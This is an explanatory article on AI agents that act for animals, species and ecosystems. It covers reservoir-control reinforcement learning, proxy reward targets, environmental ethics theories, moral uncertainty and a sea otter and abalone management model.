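# AI agents acting on behalf of ecosystems and other nonhuman stakeholders

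## What it means for an AI system to act for animals or ecosystems

AI agents that act for nonhuman stakeholders are computer systems built to serve the good of an animal, a species, an ecosystem or a natural feature such as a river. Any of these is a nonhuman stakeholder when a decision affects it and it cannot take part in making that decision. The systems have little in common technically. Some pick land for nature reserves, some kill invasive animals, some are language models used to speak for an estuary, and some provide digital wallets for gorillas in Rwanda. They share a problem that people faced long before software existed, which is how to decide on behalf of a stakeholder that nobody can consult.

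Dams show the difficulty. Sending water over a dam's spillway instead of through its turbines gives up electricity, but it carries young salmon past the turbines on their way to the sea. In February 2026, Michael Simon, a federal judge in Oregon, ordered more water spilled at eight dams on the Columbia River and its tributary the Snake, for up to 24 hours a day during the migration months. He also ordered smaller reservoirs, so that the river runs faster and colder. Schick (2026) reported in *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon* that recent survival rates among these salmon are as low as any on record. According to Newsday, young fish from the upper Snake once reached the ocean in two or three days, but the trip can now take weeks, which gives predators more time to find them.

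Spilling the water costs people money, and even that cost was disputed, although electricity is metered and billed. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, had estimated that the measures the plaintiffs wanted would raise its rates by 17 percent. In September it proposed a 6.3 percent increase to cover a $250 million shortfall, according to OPB's *Bonneville Power Administration asks to hike its electricity rates by 6.3%* (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice replied that the agency was wrongly blaming the salmon measures. Focal News' *BPA trims Northwest hydropower rate hike to 5.4% after conservation, utility challenge* (2026) reported that a settlement in December reduced the increase to about 5.4 percent, subject to federal approval. The 17 percent estimate is not strictly comparable with the later figures because it was for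 what the plaintiffs sought, not what Simon granted.

On other rivers, the competing use is farming. The Yurok Tribe won an appeals ruling over the Klamath River. *Yurok Tribe Wins Klamath River Ruling That Forces Federal Irrigation Project* (Ontong, 2026) described the ruling as a protection for the river's recovering salmon runs. According to Law360's *Tribe Says Klamath Water Plan Shorted Salmon For Irrigation*, the tribe has also challenged a yearly operating plan, arguing that the plan unlawfully promised too much water to agriculture.

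### The basic terms, at the dam

A human judge made the Columbia decision, but research groups have trained software to make similar decisions in simulation. This section uses their vocabulary.

An *AI agent* is a system that takes in information about a situation and chooses or carries out actions towards a goal. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that manages four dams on the Nile. The agent sees how much water the four reservoirs hold and what month it is, then picks the percentage of water to release from each dam. It does this once a month for 20 simulated years, making 240 decisions in total.

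The *principal* is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. For gate-control software this would ordinarily be the agency that runs the dam.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes, and a learning system learns to maximise that score. The reward function in *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2025), a system for networks of reservoirs, has four component scores. The safety score falls whenever a reservoir rises above its safe level. The supply score is the share of human water demand that the releases meet, the efficiency score counts the cost of releasing water, and the fourth score is for ecology.

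*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error towards a high total reward. The software starts with poor guesses in a simulator, receives a reward at each step, and shifts towards the choices that led to a higher total over the whole run. The total matters because a controller that releases all its water for the spring migration has none left for August. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) applied one common design to Folsom Reservoir in California. In this design, one neural network proposes a release, a second estimates how good that release was, and the first adjusts to those estimates. Reinforcement learning does not always outperform older methods. On the Nile problem, the best of the three learning methods that Osika and colleagues tried reached 68 percent of the score of an older method made for water management.

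A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. The ecology score in MARLIN is a clear example. At each time step it is

min(1, total release ÷ required minimum flow).

If the river needs 100 cubic metres a second and the dams release 80, the score is 0.8. At 100 or more, it is 1. The required minimum can change with the season, so the score can reflect some of the river's biology. But the formula adds up the releases of every reservoir in the network, so a large release at one dam can hide a nearly dry river below another. It also counts a cubic metre of water the same whether it goes through the turbines or over the spillway, so the score could have stayed the same whichever way Simon ruled on spill. On the Columbia, the water's route is most of what the parties are fighting about.

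Fu and colleagues were mainly concerned with flood response and reliable supply, so it would be unfair to treat their formula as a failed attempt at saving salmon. Spill, the quantity in the court order, is also a proxy. In The Mendocino Voice's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake River dam operations* (2026), navigation interests say that heavier spill stirs more nitrogen and other gases into the water, which can harm the fish. If they are right, spill helps only up to some level, and a system told to maximise it would exceed that level. For Folsom, Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi used a different kind of proxy. They represented demand for water, including the river's own, with the average daily releases from 1995 to 2016, leaving out flood releases. They called this a reasonable simplification for an illustrative study, and it is, but an agent trained to meet that demand learns to give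 the river roughly what past operators gave it, whether or not that was enough.

A *weight* is a number for how much one objective or party counts relative to another. In a hypothetical example, a controller rates two plans for the coming week from 0 to 1 on each of three purposes.

| Plan | Fish | Power | Farms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy spill | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Light spill | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

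With a weight of 1 on every criterion, heavy spill scores 2.2 and light spill scores 2.1. Raising the weight on power to 2 puts light spill ahead, 3.0 to 2.8. Both calculations use the same facts about the river, and the ranking switches at a power weight of about 1.33.

Designers can postpone choosing the weights. The methods that Osika and colleagues compared return a set of policies, none of which beats another on every objective, and people then pick one. But designers must still list the objectives first. For the Nile, there were four: the irrigation shortfall in Egypt, the irrigation shortfall in Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the electricity from Ethiopia's new dam. Fish and wetlands were not listed, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. In the dam problem in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, the objectives are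 likewise to meet daily water demand and prevent overflow. A court can also remove a matter from the weighing. A minimum spill ordered by a judge is what programmers call a constraint, a limit that the controller must respect even if crossing it would improve its score.

### Tool, representative, holder of powers

People say that a system "acts for" salmon when they mean quite different arrangements.

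Gate software that keeps the spill at a level its manager has chosen is a tool. The salmon benefit, but the manager is the principal, and the benefit lasts only as long as the manager wants it to. In 2023 the Biden administration agreed with tribes, states and environmental groups to invest in salmon recovery on the Columbia, and in June 2025 President Trump cancelled the deal in a memorandum about generating power. A good tool would have carried out both policies equally well. Most existing systems with an ecological purpose are tools in this sense, including the model of sea otters and abalone, the reserve planner CAPTAIN, the machines that kill invasive animals, the control systems for wind farms, power plants and grids, and the algorithms that choose where solar geoengineering would cool the planet.

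A representative speaks for a nonhuman party in a decision that humans make. At the dam, this would be a system that argued the salmon's case at the hearing on electricity rates but did not control the gates. Language models that speak for rivers, estuaries and animals are representatives in this sense. A representative can misstate the party's interest, or state it so smoothly that nobody checks. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which fifteen researchers in human-computer interaction were shown a talking koala and asked to discuss planning for bushfires. The koala was a voice agent whose written instructions drew on interviews with specialists. Participants asked where its knowledge came from and how anyone could check it. Several found it more of an educator than an advocate, since an advocate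 would have to challenge people's assumptions, and some doubted that one koala could stand for whole populations and other species. Because they were reacting to a prototype, with no actual plan at stake, the study identifies participants' concerns but cannot show whether such an agent changes decisions.

The remaining arrangement gives an agent money or powers in the nonhuman party's name. A salmon fund run by software could buy water from farmers in a dry year, or pay the power agency for an extra week of spill, without waiting for the dam's manager to agree. The digital wallets for mountain gorillas come closest to this. Legal guardians for rivers also have such powers, and whether an AI could become one depends on law as well as engineering. Mistakes are harder to catch under this arrangement because the agent's decisions take effect without a human considering them first.

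These roles can overlap. A guardian both speaks for a river and acts for it, and a manager may follow a tool's advice so regularly that the tool in effect decides. It still helps to ask who could order a system to disregard the fish. The manager can give a tool that order at any time. If the system's principal is the salmon, the manager should not have that power, but someone else must have it.

### A principal that cannot give orders

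An agent's principal can usually instruct it, correct its mistakes and dismiss it, as a client can with a lawyer. Salmon can do none of this. Small children cannot either, but the guardians who act for them were once children themselves, and a hungry child will let them know. It is also unsettled what would count as the good of a species, or whether a species has a good apart from that of its individual members.

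Biologists can count fish, and a falling count is evidence, but it is a poor substitute for a complaint because it comes late and has many causes. Chinook salmon typically spend years at sea before they return to spawn, so the number that come back reflects river conditions from several seasons ago and everything that happened in the ocean since. Public utilities on the Columbia point to studies in which ocean conditions are by far the biggest driver of survival. Many biologists answer that the river has to be safer because the ocean is getting worse. The delay and the many causes are also a practical obstacle for a learning system, which needs a reward it can trace to its own actions. Water flow provides one within the hour, which partly explains why designers use flow and leave fish out of the reward formula.

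So people must supply the AI system's goal. On the Columbia River, the parties involved include the states of Oregon and Washington, tribes with treaty rights to the salmon, and conservation and fishing groups. All of them want more salmon, and several want them partly to catch them. That does not discredit them as advocates, but it is not obvious who would speak up for the fish when their interests conflict with those of fishers.

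People must also supply the checks, and they tend to build better ones for themselves than for animals. At Detroit Dam in Oregon, the US Army Corps of Engineers is lowering a reservoir in autumn 2026 so that young Chinook can pass the dam more safely. About 220,000 people in the Salem area drink from the river below, and city officials worry that muddy water will clog the filters. *Judge Allows Detroit Lake Drawdown Despite Drinking Water Concerns for 220,000 Oregonians* (Megaw, 2026) reports that on November 4 a judge found too little evidence of likely harm to stop the operation. The emergency plan still lets the governor's office ask for a halt. The fish depend on a directive that the National Marine Fisheries Service issued in 2024, and on somebody going to court if the Corps ignores it. Going to court has worked slowly on the Columbia, where judges have rejected federal salmon plans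 at least five times in a dispute now three decades old.

Using software to act for an ecosystem adds a reason to keep monitoring it. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* that systems built on historical ecological conditions may fail as ecosystems shift, sometimes irreversibly. A human customer would notice that the service had got worse and complain, but when the system serves a river, the error lasts until someone with the authority to change the system measures the river's condition.

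### Four questions for every case

Four questions help identify what a given system does for its nonhuman stakeholder. Much can depend on the answer to each, as in the Lower Volta in Ghana, where the Akosombo and Kpong dams altered the river and deprived people downstream of their traditional livelihoods.

1. *What does the system pursue?* There are at least two ways to define what the Volta needs. One is to copy the flow the river had before the dams. The other, which *The practice and opportunities in re-operating dams for the environment* also tried, is to design a flow for a chosen result, in this case a healthy fishery for the Volta clam. The clam fishery is a human livelihood too, so the second goal is only partly for the river's sake.

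2. *How do people measure it?* Data on the Volta are scarce, so the same study estimated the state of the fishery from the river's flow with a network of probabilities. The flow is a direct measurement and the clams are an inference from it.

3. *How does the system trade it against human interests?* Owusu, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the trade-offs in re-operating dams for the environment*, found room for environmental flows if the power that Akosombo must guarantee fell by 12 to 38 percent. Where in that range the cost lands depends on which flow people ask for, so the answer to the first question sets the price.

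4. *Who chose?* Researchers drew up the candidate flows and computed what each would cost. They did not decide how much electricity Ghana should give up, and no optimisation method could have told them. That decision belongs to whoever sets Akosombo's guaranteed output. The people who gained cheap power from the dams and the people downstream who lost their living to them have good reason to want different answers.

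## Whether animals, species and ecosystems have interests to act on

The people downstream of Akosombo lost something when the dams changed the Volta. It is harder to say whether the river did, and philosophers have argued about such questions for half a century. They use *interest* to mean a stake in how things go, so a being with interests can gain or lose for its own sake. A being has *moral standing* if people ought to count its interests for its own sake, apart from any use it has to them. An agent can act on behalf of a deer if the deer has interests, but if a forest has none, an agent "acting for the forest" is acting for somebody else.

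### Four theories and one forest

An AI agent might be put in charge of a pine forest with too many deer. The deer eat the seedlings, so few young trees replace the old ones, and in hard winters some deer starve. The agent's instructions would differ under each of four well-known theories.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that only beings that can suffer or enjoy life have interests, which makes him a *sentientist*. He gives equal interests equal weight whatever the species, so a deer's pain counts as much as equal pain in a person. A pine feels nothing, and Sagoff's *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1984) explains that, for Singer, a tree has an "interest" in water only in the way a car has one in oil. On this theory, the agent would protect the deer, mice and birds from suffering and treat the pines as their food and shelter. It could kill some deer if that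 spared the others more suffering than it caused.

Tom Regan rejected adding up benefits and harms across individuals. In *The Philosophy of Animal Rights*, he wrote that each animal has a life that goes better or worse for that animal, regardless of its usefulness to people. He called such animals "subjects-of-a-life" and held that they have rights, which a larger benefit to others does not override. An agent following Regan would not shoot one deer to leave more food for the rest. The theory covers mammals most clearly, but in a later preface to his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan argued that it also covers birds and may cover fish.

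Paul Taylor went further and included every living thing. A pine grows, heals and reproduces in its own way, and Taylor held that this gives it a good of its own even though it feels nothing. In a passage quoted by O'Sullivan (1990), he thought that anyone clear-minded, unbiased and well informed about the lives of organisms would favor this outlook. The theory is appealing because it covers so much of life. *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value* observes that the other theories deny standing to the overwhelming majority of organisms. But an agent charged with protecting every pine, beetle and fungus can hardly do anything without harming some of them. Taylor's answer was largely to leave wild things alone, so an agent following his theory would keep loggers out but would not stop deer from eating plants.

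The American forester Aldo Leopold proposed an *ecocentric* "land ethic", which judges actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place. Leopold hunted all his life, and Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) that this was neither stupid nor hypocritical, because the land ethic is founded on the good of the community, while the defence of animals is founded on the pain of individuals. Where deer had eaten a forest's seedlings, an agent following the land ethic would shoot deer until the seedlings grew back.

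### The argument that a forest has no interests

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, distinguished agents who are mouthpieces, passing on only what the principal tells them, from agents such as trustees, who use their own judgement. A dog cannot give a mouthpiece instructions, but Feinberg saw no logical reason why it could not be the entirely passive principal of a trustee, as small children already are. The principal must have interests, however, because a being without them has, in his phrase, no "behalf" to act in.

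He then argued that interests arise from desires and aims, and that a creature can desire something only if it has at least rudimentary beliefs. Trees have no beliefs, so they have no desires and no interests. The same is true of a species, even when its individual members, such as elephants, do want things. Companies and states also lack minds, but unlike species they have rules and officers who act under them, and their interests are ultimately those of their members.

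Feinberg still thought people had a duty to protect species, and that this could matter more than saving one animal, but he believed they owed that duty to future human beings. On his account, the forest's agent could be a trustee for the deer but could look after the pines only for people's sake, as a caretaker looks after the Taj Mahal for the people who love it.

Feinberg's argument is most open to attack where it requires beliefs. When he first listed what mere things lack, he included "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments", all of which a pine has. He tightened the requirement only when he came to plants. *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane, 2014) recounts Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 argument that even the focus on feeling is a mistake. Pleasure and pain evolved as signals that steer an animal towards what keeps it alive, and an amoeba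 steers itself by chemistry to the same end. If that end is what matters, then amoebas and pines have a good of their own. A sentientist can answer that pain matters to the animal whatever it evolved for, since chronic pain is bad for the animal even when it warns of nothing.

Goodpaster's argument needs a way of identifying an organism's goals that does not assume nature had purposes in mind. Biocentrists, who extend standing to all living things, have mostly borrowed one from the philosopher Larry Wright. Doing F is the function of a trait T when two conditions hold:

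- T exists because it does F, meaning that natural selection favoured ancestors whose T did F.
- F happens as a consequence of T's being there.

Pumping blood is therefore the function of the heart. Thumping is not, because although hearts thump, no ancestor survived on account of the noise.

Harley Cahen used the same distinction against ecosystems in 1988. His test for moral standing, which *Consider the Xenobot* lists among many that philosophers have proposed, was "genuine goal-directedness". Goals, unlike by-products, can give rise to interests. In the pine forest, each tree grows towards the light and fungi feed on whatever falls. Each organism is pursuing its own survival, and the canopy's recovery after a storm is a by-product, like the thump of the heart, even though the forest appears to repair itself. Recovery would be a goal only if selection favoured some communities over others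 because they recover well. Mainstream evolutionary theory explains traits by selection among individuals, so on Cahen's argument recovery is not a goal of the forest.

### How well ecocentrists can answer

McShane objects to the reliance on selection. The argument depends on biologists being able to say which things selection acts on, and they have since divided that question into several. *Replicators* make copies of themselves, *interactors* meet the environment directly, and *evolvers* come to show adaptations over time. By rough consensus, only genes are replicators. Interactors may include organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems, while the main candidates for evolvers are species and genes. Cahen's side needs a category that includes individual organisms but excludes every larger whole, and none of these three does.

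She also objects that Wright's definition equates what is good for an organism now with what helped its ancestors, although in a fast-changing climate the old behaviour may kill it. Both objections are strong reasons to stop using selection as the test of interests. They do not show that forests pass some better test, and McShane does not claim that they do.

Another reply comes from medicine. McShane notes that about 10,000 species of bacteria live in the human body and help regulate metabolism, immunity and mood. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* concludes that human "individuals" are themselves ecological collectives, so being a collective cannot disqualify anything from moral consideration. This threatens Singer's and Regan's views less than it seems to, because they count a person on the grounds that there is somebody whose life goes well or badly. The bacteria do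 not change that, and nobody has found a comparable point of view in a forest.

The same work has a better argument that does not rely on interests. Following David Hume and Charles Darwin, it traces morality to feelings and holds that people can feel loyalty to a community as a whole, including the land. This plausibly explains why people care about forests, but Newman points out in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments* that such loyalty gives reasons only to people who feel it. If a logging firm's owners feel no loyalty to the forest, the argument gives them no reason to stop cutting.

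Newman also doubts that words such as "healthy" can support the idea of ecosystem welfare. They can describe how well a forest functions, which doesn't show that anyone benefits, or they can mean that things are going well for the forest, which requires a subject for whom they go well. Some philosophers argue that functional organisation itself gives a thing interests, but this would give interests to too many things. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses this standard objection, known as the "Problem of Scope". Machines are functionally organised too, so if the pines have interests on this ground, the software that manages them may as well.

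The most promising option for an ecocentrist, one of five that McShane lists, is to deny that everything good must be good *for* someone. A forest with many species might then be a better thing to have in the world than a plantation, whether or not the forest has interests. But ecocentrists would have to explain why diversity matters if no one gains from it, and how much suffering it is worth. The agent's job would then be to maintain something valuable, and it would have no client.

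### Individuals against wholes

If the land ethic requires killing deer for the good of the community, it seems to require killing people too, since they also belong to the community and do it more damage. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* describes how critics rejected the theory because of this implication. Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism".

Callicott later softened his position, holding that communities and their individual members both have value for their own sake. He also held that duties that come from closer and older communities, such as a family or nation, take precedence over duties to the land, and that stronger interests take precedence over weaker ones. By 1998 he had repudiated many of the conclusions of his 1980 essay.

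The revision removes the worst implication, but the rules can still conflict. Suppose a logging town would lose a season's income if it spared an ancient forest. The rule about closer communities favours the town, while the rule about stronger interests might favour the forest, if a forest can have interests at all. Newman makes a similar point with a hypothetical rainforest whose managers ban hunting and clearing for the ecosystem's sake, threatening the way of life of the Indigenous community that lives there. Even if the managers recognise value in both the ecosystem and the community, they still need to decide how much weight to give each.

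Sagoff thought animal defenders and environmentalists could not be reconciled, because of the amount of suffering in nature. A lioness might have 20 cubs in her life and a cod a million young or more, but in a stable population only one survives to replace each parent. The others die, mostly from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Sagoff argued that if people must relieve animal suffering wherever they reasonably can, they should start in the wild. He suggested, with some mockery, that governments could leave out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat the animals' dens and turn national parks into humane farms. An environmentalist has to regard these proposals as absurd, but Sagoff claimed that a consistent follower of Singer has to take them seriously.

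A follower of Regan might reply that rights only forbid people to harm animals, and that a wolf violates nobody's rights. Sagoff anticipated this reply. He argued that basic human rights include a right to subsistence, which obliges society to rescue the starving, so anyone who gives animals rights in the same sense owes them rescue too. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because one can hold that animals have a right not to be killed without giving them every right that people have.

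Followers of Singer can say that interference would probably cause more suffering than it prevented. This is a good answer for now, but it depends on humans being ignorant and clumsy. An agent that could feed and sterilise deer cheaply and safely would weaken it. The size of the problem also depends on which animals can feel. If newly hatched cod do not suffer, most of the deaths in Sagoff's tally no longer count towards it.

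Jamieson, in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998), tried to reconcile the two sides. On his theory, value depends on sentient beings, but they can value a forest for its own sake, as they value works of art. Someone who accepts this can defend both the deer and the forest, but the theory does not settle what to do when the deer are eating the forest. Conservationists face that kind of choice whenever they consider killing an invasive species.

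### Which forest to protect

An agent with a clear instruction to protect a forest still has to know what the forest is supposed to be like. Ecologists call this reference state a *baseline*. For example, a forest might have been mostly oak in 1850 before logging and fire control turned it into pine, and by 2080 the area might be too dry for either.

If the agent used the past as its baseline, it would cut pines and plant oaks. Restoration projects often work this way. On the edge of Colorado's eastern plains, where McShane lives, these projects try to return farms and ranches to the shortgrass prairie that was there before. The approach assumed that whatever once did well in a place would do well there again, but climate change is undermining that assumption. It also isn't obvious why the baseline should be 1850 rather than 1650.

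The forest's present state is easier to measure, and most people who use the forest are familiar with it. But choosing it preserves whatever damage people have already done, and the agent would have to do more each year to counteract the drying climate.

A baseline can also be a capacity, such as the forest's ability to adapt and keep a variety of species. The agent might then bring in drought-tolerant trees from further south. Conservation biologists call such moves *assisted colonisation*, and they may save a species while changing its new location, for better or worse. This baseline suits a changing climate best, but it is vague. Almost any forest can turn into something else, such as scrub, so someone still has to decide which changes count as adaptation and which as collapse.

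Ecologists can narrow the choice by finding out what grew in 1850 and predicting which trees will survive in 2080 and how many bird species each option would support. They can also measure how stable a forest is in a given respect, and *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* accepts that many natural systems show significant stability in some respects and persist on human time scales. But these findings don't make oak better than pine. Calling a forest "damaged" or "healthy" involves a judgement about which state people ought to want, and more data can't supply that judgement, so two ecologists who agree on every prediction about the forest could still disagree about what to plant.

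### Proposals to aim AI beyond human interests

Most work on aligning AI tries to make systems follow human values. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) proposes that AI should also avoid harming the biosphere, defined as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent. Korecki's main argument is that AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms humans, so AI should not harm the biosphere. His fallback is an argument from duty. Harming the biosphere is wrong in itself if it has moral rights, and even if it has none, people still owe it to future generations to keep the Earth habitable.

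The argument depends on what counts as harm. Korecki defines harm to the biosphere as a significant reduction in its "future possibilities of becoming", or more simply in the number of living things it can support. Death itself doesn't count, since predators kill constantly. The two measures can give different results. Fertiliser running into a lake, for example, may increase the amount of algae while reducing the range of things the lake can become. The first premise is also doubtful in the cases people actually dispute. Draining one wetland for farmland may reduce the biosphere's possibilities and still leave the people nearby better fed.

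Korecki acknowledges that his main argument is anthropocentric. He also considers the fear that a biospheric AI might kill people because they destroy the biosphere, and answers that humans are part of it. But a definition of harm that accepts individual deaths protects humankind at most, not any particular person. Regan made much the same objection to Leopold.

His practical suggestions are more cautious than his principle. He thinks people understand the biosphere too poorly for AI to optimise it, and would rather use AI to study it, for instance by decoding animal communication. He suggests that language models might represent ecosystems in legal disputes. He also imagines machines whose bodies depend on natural cycles, which would give them no incentive to destroy the biosphere. Humans depend on the same cycles and damage them anyway, so dependence looks like a weak safeguard.

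In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok criticise "human-centred AI", a phrase used throughout the European Union's AI strategy. They argue that it continues the habit of putting human needs first, which they say caused the ecological crisis. In their view, AI takes lithium, water and energy from the Earth and then helps people treat the Earth as something to remake. They also criticise "sustainable AI" for presenting the climate as a technical fault for humans to repair. They want engineers to learn from natural processes, which run on sunlight and produce things that decay.

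They are right that a system can serve an environmental goal and still consume a lot of natural resources. But their alternative is mostly about how people should build machines and think about nature, and it does not settle whether the forest's agent should shoot the deer. They describe the biosphere as having many centres that support one another, which ignores cases where one centre eats another. Their suspicion of repair is also a problem on a river that people have already dammed, because declining to intervene there means the dams continue to control its flow.

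Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026) presents a competing view, sentientism, which bases moral consideration on sentience. At the most demanding of its three levels, AI systems would give full weight to the interests of all sentient beings. At the middle level, they would avoid causing significant suffering when this requires only a small sacrifice, such as slightly changing a self-driving car's route. The least demanding level covers only how language models talk about animals. Animal Ethics notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude model already mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings.

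The middle level is the easiest of these proposals to put into practice, because it asks for small adjustments and leaves a system's purpose alone. For the same reason, it gives no guidance when protecting animals is expensive. It also doesn't protect the pines for their own sake, and the organisation's *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* argues against doing so. If applied in full, the two programmes are incompatible, because a biospheric agent would treat a wolf killing a deer as part of a healthy cycle, while a sentientist agent would treat it as suffering to prevent if possible.

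### Acting without knowing which theory is right

The agent's designers may have to act before anyone settles these disputes. They can assign each theory a probability of being right and consider what each recommends. In a hypothetical version of the deer problem, they give the land ethic 40 percent, Singer's theory 35 percent and Regan's 25 percent, then rate three policies from 0 to 10 by each theory's standards.

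| Policy | Land ethic (40%) | Singer (35%) | Regan (25%) | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot deer | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Fertility control | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.85 |
| Leave them alone | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3.45 |

If the designers follow the theory they find most probable, the agent shoots deer. If they multiply each option's score under each theory by that theory's probability and add up the results, the agent uses fertility control, which isn't the worst option under any of the theories. Taking moral uncertainty into account usually favours policies that are acceptable under several theories over one that scores very highly under a single theory.

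The common scale is a problem because a point on the land ethic's scale may not be worth the same as a point on Singer's. An ecocentrist may say that losing a forest is far worse than anything that could happen to a few hundred deer. If the designers multiply the land ethic's scores by more than about 3.3, shooting the deer again scores highest. Regan's theory hardly fits a scale, since it treats killing the deer as forbidden, not just bad. It would work more like a constraint, such as the judge's minimum spill on the Columbia, but if every theory with a small probability could impose constraints, the agent might have no permitted actions left.

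One way to avoid comparing the theories' points on a single scale is to have advocates for each theory bargain. They get votes in proportion to their theory's probability and trade concessions. The ecocentrists, for example, might give up shooting in return for a larger reserve. Someone still has to set the shares of votes and decide what happens if the advocates cannot agree.

Uncertainty also gives the designers a reason to avoid steps they cannot undo, because they may later change their minds about the theories. This is a strong reason not to let a species die out and a weaker reason not to shoot deer, since a deer's death is also irreversible.

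Designers who leave the pines out of the formula, as the Nile researchers left out fish, are in effect treating it as certain that pines do not matter for their own sake. Few people who know the arguments could be that sure. But the same reasoning gives a little weight to any theory that someone can defend, including theories that machines have interests, so the designers also have to decide which theories to include.

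## Sea otters and abalone: weighing two protected species and a fishery

Canadian law protects both the sea otter and the northern abalone, a large sea snail that the otter eats. Fur hunters nearly wiped out the otters, and poachers still take the abalone. Officials wrote recovery plans for the two species without considering how the recovery of one would affect the other. Chadès, Curtis and Martin (2012), in *Setting realistic recovery targets for two interacting endangered species*, modeled both species together and used methods from artificial intelligence to look for a way to manage them jointly. Other researchers have since made the model a common test for learning software, so several rules for weighing nonhuman stakeholders have been tried on the same two species.

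### The model

The model is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a problem in which someone acts repeatedly without knowing exactly what will happen. It has four parts.

*States* are the situations the manager can face. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) describes 21 levels of otter numbers and 39 levels of abalone, giving 819 combinations.

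*Actions* are what the manager can do. There are five:

- do nothing
- introduce sea otters
- enforce measures against abalone poaching
- control sea otters, which means removing some
- split the effort between anti-poaching and otter control.

*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. At every step, both populations grow in the simulator, which then subtracts the otters that managers remove and the abalone that otters eat and poachers take. Oil spills kill otters at random. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action. This is only roughly true here, because the simulator tracks abalone in ten age groups but the manager sees only a total, so two populations that look the same can have different futures.

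The *reward* scores each state. According to Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, the 2012 study converted otter numbers and abalone density to a common scale and used the smaller of the two as the reward. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2016) describes the same study as indirectly using a weighted sum, with several sets of weights. These two rules can lead to different decisions.

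A solution is a *policy*, which names an action for every state and time. One can find the best policy by working backwards from the final step:

V<sub>t</sub>(x) = max<sub>a</sub> [ r(x, a) + Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | x, a) · V<sub>t+1</sub>(y) ]

V<sub>t</sub>(x) is the highest total reward the manager can expect from time t onwards, starting in state x. The bracket adds the immediate reward of action a to the average value of the states y that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. At the last step nothing follows, so only the immediate reward matters. When there are too many probabilities to calculate, reinforcement learning estimates V<sub>t</sub>(x) from simulated runs.

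*Managing Interacting Species*, a 2007 forerunner by Chadès, Martin and colleagues, compares management strategies over 50 years. If predation on abalone rises with the number of otters, the best policy is to enforce anti-poaching measures for 10 to 15 years and only then release otters. If predation depends on how many abalone there are, managers should release the otters at once. Nobody had measured which assumption was right. None of the strategies brought both species to "not at risk".

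In the 2012 results, the model predicted that otters would recover but abalone would miss their recovery targets, even with less predation and poaching. With otters present, poaching had to fall by half before abalone could reach even their short-term goals. Removing otters helped abalone slightly, and only if the model assumed strong predation. A manager guided by these results would spend money on catching poachers before deciding how to trade off otters against abalone.

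Field research has since made the conflict look milder. Kingdon (2017), in *Sea Otter Return Likely Won’t Harm Abalone Recovery*, reported that returning otters are unlikely to harm endangered abalone in the long term, partly because abalone can hide. Lee, Watson and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect effects and prey behavior mediate interactions between an endangered prey*, suggest keeping some areas for denser abalone and others for otters. None of the model's five actions divides up the coast, so software choosing among them could not select this option, whatever its reward.

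### Three ways to combine the outcomes

Suppose each party's outcome is a number u, where higher is better. The comparison of spill plans at the dam used a *weighted sum*:

S(u) = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

The *max-min rule* scores a plan by its worst outcome and picks the plan with the highest score:

M(u) = min(u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, …, u<sub>n</sub>)

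The *generalised Gini function* first sorts the outcomes from worst to best, written u<sub>(1)</sub> ≤ u<sub>(2)</sub> ≤ … ≤ u<sub>(n)</sub>, and then applies weights that shrink along the list:

G(u) = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>(1)</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>(2)</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>(n)</sub>, with w<sub>1</sub> > w<sub>2</sub> > … > w<sub>n</sub> > 0

The weighted sum assigns a weight to each species, while the Gini function assigns weights by rank, with the largest going to whichever species is doing worst. Putting all the weight on the worst-off species turns the Gini function into max-min, and making the weights equal turns it into a plain sum.

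In an invented example, a manager has two plans.

| Plan | Otters | Abalone | Sum (weights of 1) | Max-min | Gini (2/3, 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **1.2** | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | **0.55** | **0.55** |

The sum ranks A above B because the otters gain more than the abalone lose. Max-min ranks B higher, and so does the Gini function, which scores A at 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5. The Gini function would rank A higher if the weight on the worse-off species fell below about 0.58.

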